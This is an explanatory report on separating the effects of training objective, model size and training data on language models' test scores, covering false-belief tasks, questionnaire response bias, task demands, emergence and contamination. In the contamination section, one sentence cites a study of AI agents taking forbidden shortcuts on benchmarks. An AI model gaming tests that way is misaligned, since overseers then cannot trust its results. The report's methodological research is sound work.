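# How training objective, model size and training data affect the cognitive abilities of language models, and why few studies separate them

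## The three factors and the tests used on language models

A language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models. Since about 2022, psychologists and computer scientists have been giving these models tests normally given to people, such as logic puzzles, choices between gambles and stories about what a character knows. The models often do well, but it is much less clear why, because any two of them are likely to differ at once in training objective (the quantity that training optimises), size (how many adjustable numbers the network contains) and training data (the text it learned from). Few people have run the experiments needed to separate the effects of these three factors.

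### From text to a trained model

Text reaches the network as tokens, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones. The graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) splits the sentence "Leiden is beautiful in summer." into seven tokens: "Lei", "den", "is", "beautiful", "in", "summer" and the full stop. The adjustable numbers inside the network are called parameters, and their count, N, ranges from millions to over a trillion. D is the number of tokens the network processes during training.

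Pretraining is the first and longest stage. The network works through a large general corpus, and at each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then looks at the token that does come next and computes a loss. For a text with n predicted tokens, the next-token loss is

L = −(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where xᵢ is the token at position i and p is the probability the network gave it after seeing everything before it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a half-trained network has seen "Lei" and gives the six tokens that follow the probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.01, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.5. Their negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.61, 4.61, 2.30, 3.00 and 0.69, which average 2.15. More than a third of the total comes from "beautiful", the token the network least expected. Training nudges every parameter in the direction that lowers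 L, and does this again and again over billions or trillions of tokens. Researchers often report e to the power L, the perplexity. Here it is 8.6, which means the network was about as unsure as if it had to pick among 8.6 equally likely tokens.

The formula has no term for logic, arithmetic or other people's beliefs. If a base model (a network that has only been pretrained) can handle them, it learned to do so as a by-product of predicting text.

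Developers then put the base model through post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns from example instructions paired with good responses. In preference tuning, it learns to produce answers that people, or a second model standing in for them, rate highly. For mathematics and code, developers can use a program that checks each answer and returns a reward, such as +1 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong. Training then maximises the average reward over answers the model itself generates, rather than the probability of the next token in existing text. Van Duijn and colleagues note that each phase may introduce both a new dataset and a new loss function. So a model before post-training differs from the same model afterwards in both training objective and training data.

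### Each factor is a bundle

Data is the broadest of the three factors. It covers the amount of text, its composition (the shares of web pages, code, books and other sources), its quality, how often passages repeat, and the order in which the text is used in training. These are hard to vary separately. Filters that remove hate speech, for example, can also remove harmless text in African American English, which changes the composition of the data. Removing duplicate documents reduces repetition but also shrinks the corpus. Order matters because many developers begin with general web text and add more mathematics and code later. Shah and Varma (2025), in *The potential – and the pitfalls*, warn that when a model seems to acquire abilities in the same sequence as a child, the sequence may be an artifact of the order of its training text.

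"Objective" here means the pretraining loss, which for some models involves predicting hidden words in the middle of a sentence, and any rewards used in later training. The boundary between objective and data is blurry. Supervised fine-tuning, for example, normally keeps the next-token loss and changes the text, so calling it a change of objective is a bit imprecise.

Size is given as a single number, N, but two networks with the same N can differ in depth and width, and some designs use only part of their parameters for any one token. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations, is roughly 6 × N × D, so a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. Researchers can reasonably compare models of different sizes using either the same text or the same compute, but these comparisons test different things. A model with twice the parameters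 needs twice the compute to train on the same text, and with the same compute it can train on only half as much.

### A psychological test, item by item

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the false-belief task in a 1983 study of children. In the task, someone moves an object while its owner is away, and the child has to say where the owner will look for it. For *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022), Trott, Jones and colleagues wrote new passages of this type and gave them to people and to OpenAI's GPT-3.

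In one passage, Sean leaves his book in a box and goes to the kitchen. While he is away, Anna moves the book to a basket. Sean returns and wants to continue reading. The passage ends mid-sentence with "Sean thinks the book is in the", and the candidate answers are "box" and "basket". The correct answer is "box", because Sean doesn't know that Anna moved the book. In a matching true-belief passage, Sean watches Anna move the book, so the correct answer is "basket".

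Nobody has to ask the model a question. The researcher feeds in the passage, reads off the probabilities for the next word and computes the log-odds of the two locations:

log-odds = log p(box) − log p(basket)

If the model gives "box" a probability of 0.30 and "basket" 0.10 (these numbers are also invented), the log-odds are log 3, or 1.10. A positive value means the model finds "box" more likely, which is correct for the false-belief passage. If the probabilities are 0.15 and 0.45 in the true-belief version, the log-odds are −1.10, which is also correct because the answer there is "basket". The score doesn't include the probability of any other words.

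This gives two measures that are easy to confuse. Accuracy depends only on the sign of the log-odds, and sensitivity is the difference in log-odds between the two conditions. A model with log-odds of 2.0 on the false-belief passage and 0.5 on the true-belief one is sensitive to what Sean saw, because its log-odds are higher on the false-belief passage, as they should be. But it still favours the box both times, so it gets half the items wrong.

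Trott and colleagues wrote 12 stories in 16 versions each. The versions vary whether the character sees the object being moved, which location the text mentions first, which it mentions last, and whether the final sentence reports a thought or only an action ("Sean goes to get the book from the"). Each version mentions each location exactly twice. This balancing matters because GPT-3 tended to favour the original location when the text mentioned it first. In a less balanced set of passages, that bias could have been mistaken for an understanding of beliefs.

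### Accuracy and likeness to people

People also make mistakes on these passages. In that experiment they were right 82.7% of the time, compared with 74.5% for GPT-3. The human figure excludes participants who failed an attention check. Among all participants who named one of the two locations, accuracy was 73.1%.

Besides accuracy, researchers can measure whether a model gives the answers that people give, right or wrong. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) ran the same passages through 41 models whose parameters anyone can download, and reported both measures. They measured similarity to people by how much of the item-to-item variation in people's answers a model's log-odds could account for, which is called psychometric predictive power.

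Accuracy and likeness to people can diverge completely. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022), one of the studies that started the field, Binz and Schulz gave GPT-3 twelve classic problems. It solved only six, but they classed all twelve answers as human-like because the six errors were ones that people commonly make. One problem says that 5 machines need 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, and asks how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets. The correct answer is 5 minutes, but 100 is tempting, and GPT-3 gave the tempting answer to all three puzzles of this sort. Hagendorff and Fabi, in *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (2023), found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 avoided such errors, which made them more accurate but less like people.

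A model can also show the same effect as people while making mistakes that people make much less often. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 54 models on 13 tasks from psychology. In one task, the model reads a series of letters and reports whether the current letter matches the one two steps back. Like people, the models wrongly reported a match more often when the current letter matched one at a different distance. But they also reported matches on 33% of ordinary non-matching letters, compared with 7% for people.

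Better language models are not reliably more like human readers. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) compared models' word probabilities with the time people took to read Chinese text. The largest model fitted one collection of reading times best, but on another, a thoroughly trained model with 1.4 billion parameters fitted worse than one with 14 million. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) argues that superhuman prediction is fine in an application but a fault in a model of a human reader. Researchers studying training factors therefore have to choose the outcome first, since a change that raises either predictive accuracy or likeness to human readers may lower the other.

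### What one finished model can show

Early studies mostly tested models that companies had already released, and their results were fragile. Binz and Schulz gave GPT-3 a well-known puzzle in which four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the task is to choose which to turn over to check that every vowel has an even number on its back. GPT-3 correctly chose A and 7, but when the same cards were listed as 4, 7, A and K, it chose A and K. Binz and Schulz also suspected that well-known puzzles like this one were in GPT-3's training data.

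*Machine Psychology* (Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier work and sets out a research programme of the same name. It distinguishes benchmarks, which exist mainly to compare and improve performance, from machine-psychology experiments, which start from a hypothesis about what lies behind a behaviour and need control conditions to rule out other explanations. The paper therefore advises researchers to reword old tests with new characters and events, use large batteries of varied prompts, and shuffle the answer options, because models tend to favour whatever appears near the end of a prompt. It also recommends testing several model sizes and, where possible, using more than one scoring method.

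This advice is good, but nearly all of it concerns the test. A researcher could follow all of it with one finished model and still not know what produced the score. The GPT-3 version in the false-belief study had 175 billion parameters, was trained on hundreds of billions of tokens of web text, books and Wikipedia, and had some extra fine-tuning on instructions. With only one value for each factor, it is impossible to tell from the score of 74.5% whether a model half the size would have done as well, or whether a corpus without novels would have been enough. The fine-tuning is a separate problem, because Trott and colleagues wanted to know what exposure to language alone can produce, and had ruled out models with reinforcement learning from human feedback for that very reason.

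In *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) say that a match between people and a single model is at most "proof of possibility". That seems right, and such proof is useful. GPT-3 showed that a network with no built-in notion of a person can become sensitive to what a character knows. Shah and colleagues argue that researchers have to compare models to find out which parts of training are necessary. This is difficult with closed models because, as Trott and colleagues (2026) point out, most providers do not disclose the number of parameters or training tokens.

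### Confounds, ablations and factorial designs

Comparing two finished models introduces a different problem, the confound, which is something that changes together with the factor under study and could explain the result instead. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), a study of how well models recall facts, notes that newer generations of models differ in both size and data quality. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) follows one model family through successive saved copies, and notes that the differences between them do not isolate the objective from the data. *CxMP* (2026), a test of grammatical constructions, compares next-token models with models that fill in hidden words. The word-filling models did better despite having far less training data, so a larger corpus cannot be the reason. But the training texts also differed, and a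 word-filling network can use the words on both sides of a gap.

Researchers usually separate the factors with an ablation, in which they train a model again with one ingredient changed or removed and everything else fixed. If a model trained without code scores lower than one trained on the same amount of text with code, the cause is either the missing code or the text that replaced it. An ablation measures the effect of one change at one setting of everything else, and the effect may differ at other settings. The accuracies below are invented.

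| | Corpus without code | Corpus with code |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 52% | 53% |
| Large model | 60% | 72% |

A researcher who can only afford small models finds that training on code adds one point and concludes that code hardly matters, but in the large model it adds twelve. Increasing the model's size without adding code gains eight points. Adding the separate gains of one and eight points to the score of the small model without code predicts 61% for the large model with code, but the actual figure is 72%. The eleven-point difference is an interaction, an effect that the two factors have only in combination.

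A factorial design detects this because it includes every combination of the factor levels. The false-belief passages already use such a design, with four features at two levels each, which gives 16 versions of every story. Applying it to training requires a separate model for every combination, so two objectives, three sizes and three corpora require 18 models. Each combination also needs several runs with different seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in training, such as the starting parameters), because otherwise a gap of a few points may be due to chance.

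This report calls a study of training factors systematic if it varies each factor while holding the others fixed, tests combinations of factors to reveal interactions, and uses more than one seed for every combination. *Beyond Static and Linear* (2026), which looks for the attention mechanism that best predicts human reading times, comes fairly close on a small scale. It trains each version of its network from scratch in two sizes, on three corpora, with three seeds. However, the corpora differ in both amount of text and composition, so either could explain a difference in results between them, and all the networks share the same training objective, next-token prediction.

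## Choosing a test that means the same for every model

Before training models with different objectives, sizes and corpora, a researcher needs a test to compare them on. Psychologists judge a test by its construct validity, the degree to which it measures the ability it is meant to measure. A study of training factors also needs the test to measure the same ability in every model. If small models fail because they can't follow the answer format, and large ones fail because they can't do the reasoning, the gap between their scores doesn't measure a difference in reasoning.

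Digit span, for example, tests people's short-term memory by showing them a list of digits and asking them to repeat it once it has gone. In the text version that Hou and colleagues included in CogBattery, their set of 13 psychological tasks, the digits stay in the prompt, so a model can copy them. The 54 models repeated 75% of nine-digit lists correctly, compared with 33% for people. When the task was to repeat three digits in reverse order, models got 61% right and people 96%. Hou and colleagues do not treat these scores as measures of memory capacity. If a change in training raised them, the model would have become better at copying or reversing digits.

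### Response bias in questionnaires

Questionnaires can mislead in a way that is harder to notice. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 56 post-trained models 29 instruments, each a scale or task that measures one trait. Five measure personality and 24 measure willingness to take risks. They compared the models' results with existing data from people.

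The scale for neuroticism includes the items "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". Agreeing that you worry raises the score, so that item is forward-keyed. Agreeing that you keep your cool lowers it, so that one is reverse-keyed. Meyer and colleagues describe each answer x as

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

where m is the midpoint of the answer scale, θ is the respondent's level of the trait, and k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The term b is response bias, a tendency towards one end of the scale whatever the item is about, and ε is noise.

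On a response scale from 1 to 5, the midpoint m is 3. Ignoring noise, a model with no trait deviation (θ = 3) and a bias of +0.8 answers 3.8 to every item. On a neuroticism scale with only forward-keyed items, it scores 3.8 and looks fairly neurotic. To score a reverse-keyed item, the researcher flips the answer around the midpoint, which turns 3.8 into 2.2. A balanced scale averages the two and gives 3.0, which is correct. A scale with only reverse-keyed items would give 2.2, and the model would look unusually calm.

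A strong trait raises a respondent's average raw answer on forward-keyed items and lowers it on reverse-keyed ones, whereas bias moves both averages in the same direction. Across a group of respondents, the covariance of the two averages is therefore the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait, so a positive correlation means that bias varies more than the trait. The correlations for the five personality traits ran from −0.69 to −0.82 among 20,993 people and from +0.61 to +0.81 among the models.

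If ρ is the correlation, the share of the variation between respondents that comes from bias is (1 + ρ)/2. For neuroticism, this share was 84% in models (ρ = 0.68) and 9% in people (ρ = −0.82). Over all five traits, it was 81 to 90% in models and 9 to 16% in people. The models' shares would also be high if every model had the same strong trait, because the formula only measures differences between respondents. That doesn't seem to be the explanation, because the models' estimated traits clustered near the midpoint.

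Psychologists often check a questionnaire's internal consistency, which is high when answers to different items rise and fall together. Using this check to choose tests for models would make matters worse, because it would favor the instruments that bias distorts most. In models, almost all of the consistency came from the lack of reverse-keyed items. Across the 29 instruments, the share of reverse-keyed items correlated −0.95 with the average correlation between items, compared with −0.41 in people. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' answers looked like those of respondents with a stable trait, but on balanced instruments the consistency fell to around zero.

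Larger models have this problem too. Among 46 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, bias fell slightly with size, but the correlations (−0.14 to −0.25) were not statistically significant. The ten proprietary models were less biased than the open ones but more biased than the average person. Meyer and colleagues tested no base models, so it is still unknown whether the bias comes from pretraining or post-training.

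### What bias does to a test with right answers

Personality and risk instruments have no correct answers, so the figure of 81 to 90% should not be applied to tests that do. On a reasoning test, a preference for the first option lowers the score instead of creating a false trait, but it can still make a comparison between models misleading. In an invented example with two options per item, a model's log-odds for the correct answer are the sum of an ability of 0.5 and a bias of 0.8 towards the first option. The log-odds are 1.3 when the correct answer comes first and −0.3 when it comes second. If the model always picks the more likely option and the correct answer comes first half the time, it gets half the items right, which is no better than chance. Another model with the same ability but a bias of 0.1 has log-odds of 0.6 and 0.4 and gets every item right.

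Researchers often put the correct answer first in half the items. This stops a biased model from gaining marks, but it doesn't separate bias from ability, and these two models would still score 50% and 100%. Showing every item in both orders and averaging the log-odds of the correct answer gives both models the same score, 0.5. This is the ability-test version of a balanced questionnaire, and it works as long as the effects of bias and ability are additive.

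One CogBattery task shows such bias directly. The model decides whether a string of letters follows the rules of an artificial grammar, then bets one or two sweets on its answer. Of the 54 models, 37 always made the same bet. Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters classified 86.7% of the strings correctly but always bet one sweet. When Hou and colleagues relabelled the bets A and B and tried both assignments, 30 of 51 models chose the same letter at least 90% of the time. Only seven reliably chose according to the amount. Most of the bets therefore reflected a preference for a label and were a poor measure of confidence.

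Bias toward one answer explains less of the results elsewhere in the battery. In n-back, the letter-matching task, models made many false alarms, and some gave nearly the same answer every time. But without the 16 models that did so in the two-step version, the false-alarm rate was still 23.8 percentage points above the human rate, down from 25.7 with them included.

### One ability or many

The CogBattery results suggest that the choice of cognitive test matters, because the tests do not all measure a single ability. In the Stroop task, the model has to name the colour in which a word appears (given as a text label) and ignore the word itself, which may name a different colour. Models' accuracy fell from 92.6% when word and colour agreed to 55.5% when they conflicted, while people's fell from 97.6% to 92.5%. On conflicting items, models answered with the word itself 37.6% of the time, compared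 with 4.2% for people.

In the nine largest models (at least 27 billion parameters), conflict lowered scores by only about 4 points more than it did in people, compared with 32 points more over all the models. The excess of n-back false alarms, however, was higher on average in these nine models than over all the models, at 35 points, though the sample is small and the interval is wide (10 to 64 points). Still, a researcher studying size could reach opposite conclusions about "cognitive control" and "working memory" depending on which of these two tasks the study included.

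Hou and colleagues also found that one dimension accounted for 39% of the variation in scores across all 13 tasks and correlated 0.80 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. They then tested whether psychologists' groupings of the tasks (working memory, cognitive control, episodic memory, social reasoning and metacognition) improved predictions. For a model family left out of the analysis, they predicted the score on each task from the main dimension of the other 12, then added the scores on tasks in the same group as predictors. The prediction error fell by 3%, with an interval from −6% to +6%. They repeated this for all 600,600 ways of dividing the tasks into groups of the same sizes, and 14.6% of those divisions did at least as well as the psychologists' groupings.

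A null result like this could mean that the analysis was too weak to detect groups. Hou and colleagues tested this by simulating scores with groups about as distinct as those in one sample of people. In 97 of 100 simulations, the psychologists' grouping was among the best 5%, so the analysis would probably have detected groups that distinct, at least for these text versions. Researchers can therefore use a label such as "working memory" to identify where a task came from, but not to predict that two tasks sharing the label will respond alike to a change in training.

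In other work, ability looks much more unified. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed 12 test scores from 591 models. Every pair of scores correlated positively, and the average correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for cognitive tests in people. A single general factor accounted for 66% of the variation. The statistical model they had planned, with four narrower abilities under the general one, produced negative variances, which are impossible, and only one narrower factor, combining knowledge and reading, remained. The general factor correlated 0.54 with the number of parameters and rose most steeply below about 10 billion.

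The choice of tests probably explains part of the difference from CogBattery. Nine of the 12 scores come from one collection of exam questions, the Massive Multitask Language Understanding benchmark, and the three scores for specialised knowledge correlate at 0.98 to 0.99. Tests this similar are likely to produce a strong general factor. Ilić and Gignac say that their narrow, verbal battery may have inflated the factor, and they leave open whether it reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning what a model has learned in training.

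A deeper problem with using either result to choose an outcome is that scores across released models may correlate only because developers tend to improve size, data and post-training together. When Hou and colleagues removed the effect of size from every task, the share of variation explained by the main dimension fell from 39% to 27%. A general factor among released models is therefore no evidence that one change in training will raise every ability. Until an experiment shows otherwise, it is safer to treat each task as a separate outcome and report any average alongside the individual scores. Testing several outcomes raises the risk of chance findings, so the researcher should name the main outcome before training begins.

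### Task demands and small models

Every test requires something besides the ability it is meant to measure, such as understanding the question or putting the answer in the right form. Developmental psychologists call these extra requirements task demands and have long argued about how often they make young children look less able than they are. Hu and Frank asked whether task demands have the same effect on small language models in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024).

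They tested 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using a less demanding and a more demanding test of each ability. For predicting the last word of a passage, the less demanding test measured the probability the model gave that word. The more demanding test measured the same probability after putting a question before the passage, "What word is most likely to come next in the following text?" For judging grammar, the less demanding test compared the probabilities of two sentences, while the more demanding one asked the model which was more grammatical. For two kinds of reasoning problem, the less demanding test compared the probabilities of fixed answer options, while the more demanding one had the model write its own answer.

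Models generally scored lower on the demanding version, and the gap was larger for smaller models. The effect of size on the gap was statistically significant for word prediction, grammar and analogies between digit patterns, but not for trick questions. In the Pythia family, however, the gap on the reasoning problems was roughly constant across model sizes. Hu and Frank also tested two abilities at ten training checkpoints of a single model, OLMo 7B. For both abilities, the model performed well on the less demanding version earlier in training.

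A researcher who compares model sizes using only the demanding version will overestimate the effect of size on the ability itself, because part of the gain comes from better handling of the question. Similarly, a training corpus with many exam questions might raise a score by making the format familiar, without improving the reasoning.

Comparing probabilities is not always the fairer choice, though, and the scoring method can reverse a ranking. One of Hu and Frank's trick questions says that a chair and a coat together cost $13, that the chair costs $10 more than the coat, and asks for the price of the coat. The correct answer is $1.50 and the tempting one is $3. Suppose that two models give these probabilities (the numbers are invented):

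| | $1.50 | $3 | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Large model | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

If the researcher compares only the two listed answers, the small model is right and the large one is wrong. If each model generates answers according to its probabilities, the small one is right 10% of the time and the large one 40%. Similarly, in Hu and Frank's data, larger models strongly favoured the tempting answers, while small ones slightly favoured the correct answers over the tempting ones but gave much more probability to odd answers that were neither.

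Answer length is another complication. A long answer usually has a lower total probability than a short one, because each extra token multiplies the total by a number below 1. Hu and Frank averaged the log probability over tokens for the trick questions and summed it for the digit patterns. Either method can be reasonable, but models with different vocabularies may split the same answer into different numbers of tokens, so the choice of method can favour one model over another.

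Findings about models' confidence also depend on how researchers measure it. Hou and colleagues asked models to state how sure they were of their answers to general-knowledge questions, and also measured the probabilities the models assigned to the two answer options. They scored each measure by how well it separated right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the 41 models that allowed a fair comparison, stated confidence scored 0.57 and the probabilities scored 0.76. Researchers who used only stated confidence would conclude that most models have little information about whether their answers are wrong, although the probabilities contain that information.

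### Smooth progress and sudden scores

The scoring rule can change how performance appears to vary with model size, even when the test and the models' answers stay the same. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it. Some of these abilities seemed to appear suddenly at a certain size. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the suddenness came mainly from all-or-nothing scoring.

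Suppose an answer has five tokens and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of a completely correct answer is p⁵, and the average number of wrong tokens is 5 × (1 − p).

| p | Whole answer correct | Average wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 8% | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |

The number of wrong tokens falls by the same amount in each row, while the percentage of correct answers hardly moves at first and then rises sharply. All-or-nothing scoring can also make an interaction appear where none exists. If adding code to the corpus raises p from 0.5 to 0.6 in a small model and from 0.8 to 0.9 in a large one, the benefit is the same in both. With all-or-nothing scoring, the gain is 5 percentage points in the small model and 26 in the large one, so only large models seem to learn much from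 code.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on models from the GPT-3 family, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. The ability seemed to appear suddenly in the larger models when only fully correct answers counted, but it improved smoothly when the same answers were scored by the number of edits needed to correct them. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that other researchers had reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under one of two scoring rules. One gives a point only if the whole answer matches exactly, and the other only if the correct option gets the highest probability.

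Small test sets can also make a weak ability look absent. A model that solves 0.3% of problems will usually score zero on a test of 100. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic problems, even the smallest GPT-3 model did better than chance.

Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists think their argument doesn't fully dispel the idea of emergence, and the 2026 textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* still describes the suddenness of emergence as contested. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), accepts that continuous scores smooth out some of the jumps, but describes others that remain. In some cases, training runs that differ only in their seed fall into two clusters, which suggests that some runs acquire the ability and others do not. If runs do split this way, an average over seeds describes none of them, so the researcher should report every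 run.

All-or-nothing scoring is useful for judging whether people can rely on a model's answers, since a sum with four correct digits out of five is still wrong. But for studying how a training factor works, a continuous score is the better main outcome because it shows improvement before the model gets whole answers right.

### Floors, ceilings and repeated tries

A floor effect occurs when a test is so hard that every model scores near chance, and a ceiling effect occurs when it is so easy that every model scores near the maximum. Either can hide a real difference between models. In Hu and Frank's grammar task, Pythia and OLMo models of every size scored close to chance (50%) when they had to answer a question about a pair of sentences. These scores can't show that size makes no difference to grammatical ability, because the question may have been too hard for even the largest models.

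In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) show how much scores at the top of the range depend on the measure. They gave 18 recent models 544 questions that most people find easy, many of them about images, in 136 sets of four similar questions. Each model answered every question six times. A model that gets a question right in five of its six tries has a single-try accuracy of 5/6, or 83%. If we draw four of the six tries at random, at least one is certain to be correct, but the chance that all four are correct is 5 in 15, or 33%.

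The lenient measure counted a set of four questions as solved if at least one of a model's 16 tries was correct. Every model scored between 98.5% and 100% on it, a ceiling effect that hides nearly all the differences between them. Single-try accuracy ranged from 68.7% to 97.8%, and the share of sets with all 16 answers correct ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try, and 29.4 points behind when all 16 answers had to be correct.

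Consistent accuracy is useful, especially when nobody will check each answer, but it is another all-or-nothing score. As Kelly and colleagues point out, the wider gap arises largely because repeated small errors compound, so it isn't evidence of a further ability that one model lacks.

Some of the gap is unrelated to ability. Claude Opus 5.5 declined to answer 1.6% of the time, and Kelly and colleagues counted this as failure. Counting refusals and a few cut-off answers as correct would raise its consistent score from 63.0% to 67.4%. How long a model reasons before answering made a bigger difference. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 67.6% at its highest reasoning setting and 35.3% at a low one. If a study compared training methods but left these settings at their defaults, it could easily mistake the effect of the settings for an effect of training.

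How researchers select the questions matters too. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a test panel had got wrong. This is a sensible way to avoid a ceiling, and nearly all the models they later compared came out after they had collected the questions. The same method would be risky in a training experiment. If researchers kept only the questions that the baseline model failed, almost any retrained model would seem to improve, because some of the baseline's failures would have been due to chance.

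Researchers also can't safely judge how hard a question is for models by how hard people find it. Across 19 kinds of question in the same project, human and model accuracy correlated at −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, but did well at counting objects in pictures, which the models did poorly.

### Checks before the first training run

A researcher can find most problems with a test by running it on existing models, which costs far less than training new ones. The researcher can take a few public models that span the planned range of sizes and work through the following checks.

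- Find the floor and the ceiling. On a two-choice test with 100 independent items, a model needs at least 59 correct answers to beat chance at the usual 5% level (one-sided). If the smallest model falls short, the test needs easier items or more of them.
- Work out the smallest difference that the test can detect. With 1,000 independent items and an accuracy of about 60%, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points for one model and roughly 2.2 for the difference between two. Reworded versions of one story are not independent, so they add less information than their number suggests.
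- Show each item with the answers in both orders, and see how often the choice follows the position or label instead of the content.
- Add control items that have the same format but don't need the ability, such as Stroop items in which word and colour agree. Passing them is only a minimum. In n-back, 32 models cleared Hou and colleagues' basic threshold, but 19 of those still scored below 60% when matches and non-matches counted equally.
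- Score the same models by probability and by generated answer, and with both an all-or-nothing and a continuous measure. If the ranking changes, find out why before choosing a main outcome.
- Fix the prompt, the number of worked examples, the reasoning setting, the length limit and the treatment of refusals, and use them for every model. A base model may need a plainer format than a post-trained one, in which case both should get the plainer one.
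- Repeat the test with new wording. If a model's score moves by four points, a training effect of two points on the original wording means little.

A test can pass all of these checks and still contain items that some of the models saw during training, so researchers need to check the training text separately.

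## Separating ability from exposure to the test

A model can answer a question correctly because the answer was in its training data. Contamination, the presence of test items or close copies in that data, is a problem in any evaluation. It is worse in a study of training factors, because exposure to the test tends to rise with the factors being studied.

Suppose that copies of a well-known puzzle are scattered at random through web text, at an invented average rate of one per trillion tokens. The Pythia models trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, so there is a 26% chance that their training data included the puzzle at least once. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, which would include about 15 copies. A researcher who credits the larger corpus with better reasoning may be measuring the effect of those copies. Larger models also tend to memorise more of their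 training data, so the same leaked puzzle can raise a large model's score more than a small one's.

Newer models are also more likely to have seen a test. Once a puzzle appears in a paper about language models, other papers and websites repeat it, often explaining the answer, and later models train on those pages. *The Metacognitive Bottleneck* (2025) found that accuracy on Japanese riddles rose with a model's release date but not with its number of parameters. Better training methods or more riddles in the training text could explain this.

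### Copies, near copies and practice

The simplest case of exposure is that the training text contains the test item itself. A model that has read Sean's story about the book and the box, with its answer, can complete it from memory.

The text may instead contain near copies, such as a translation or the same story with a cat in place of the book. These are harder to find. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of AI agents that take forbidden shortcuts, notes that a search for matching strings misses paraphrased items and can miss datasets derived from a benchmark. The effect of near copies on a score is also harder to judge. A model that has read fifty stories about moved objects may have learned to track beliefs, or only that the answer is usually the first location.

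A model may also have learned an item's format from other exam questions without seeing any version of the item. This involves no leak of test items, and developers often add such questions to the training data on purpose.

### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much such practice matters. They took 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and split them into those trained before and after November 2023, around when developers began to report putting instructions and question-answering text into pretraining. The two main tests were MMLU, the collection of exam questions mentioned earlier, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They fitted the accuracy A of each model with

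A = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + δG + ε

where r is the accuracy of random guessing, C is pretraining compute, c is the value of log C at which scores start to rise above chance, α is how steeply they rise after that, G is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, and ε is noise. The number of interest is δ, the advantage of newer models at equal compute. It was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

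Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then trained every model further on the same practice material and tested it again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, and δ shrank to about half a point on both tests, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

They also created the gap artificially by giving the practice material to copies of the older models and comparing these with the originals. The practised copies led by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, a lead similar to that of the newer models. When both groups then received more practice, the lead fell to 0.6 points on each test.

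The newer models could have practised the format or memorised the questions, so a further experiment changed the format and kept the questions. On two other benchmarks, ARC (school science) and HellaSwag (everyday situations), newer models had almost no advantage in cloze form, where the researcher compares the probabilities the model gives to the answers without listing them in the prompt. They led by 11 to 12 points when the prompt listed the options and asked for a letter. On MMLU, switching from listed options to cloze form cut their lead from 7 points to 1. Practice with the format is the better explanation, because a model that had memorised the answers should have kept its advantage in both forms. However, a model could have memorised a question together with the letter of its answer, which would also produce this pattern.

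The same practice also changed the scale at which ability seemed to emerge. Among the older models, MMLU scores stayed near chance up to about 10²² training operations, roughly the compute used for Pythia with 6.9 billion parameters. After 64,000 practice questions, scores began to rise at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly the compute used for Pythia with 410 million. A straight line fitted to accuracy against log compute explained 95% of the variation after practice, up from 63%. Schaeffer and colleagues had attributed sudden jumps mainly to all-or-nothing scoring, but here a continuous score still rose sharply. As in Hu and Frank's experiments, the small models' low scores probably came partly from the demands of the test.

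### Can the correction remove a real difference?

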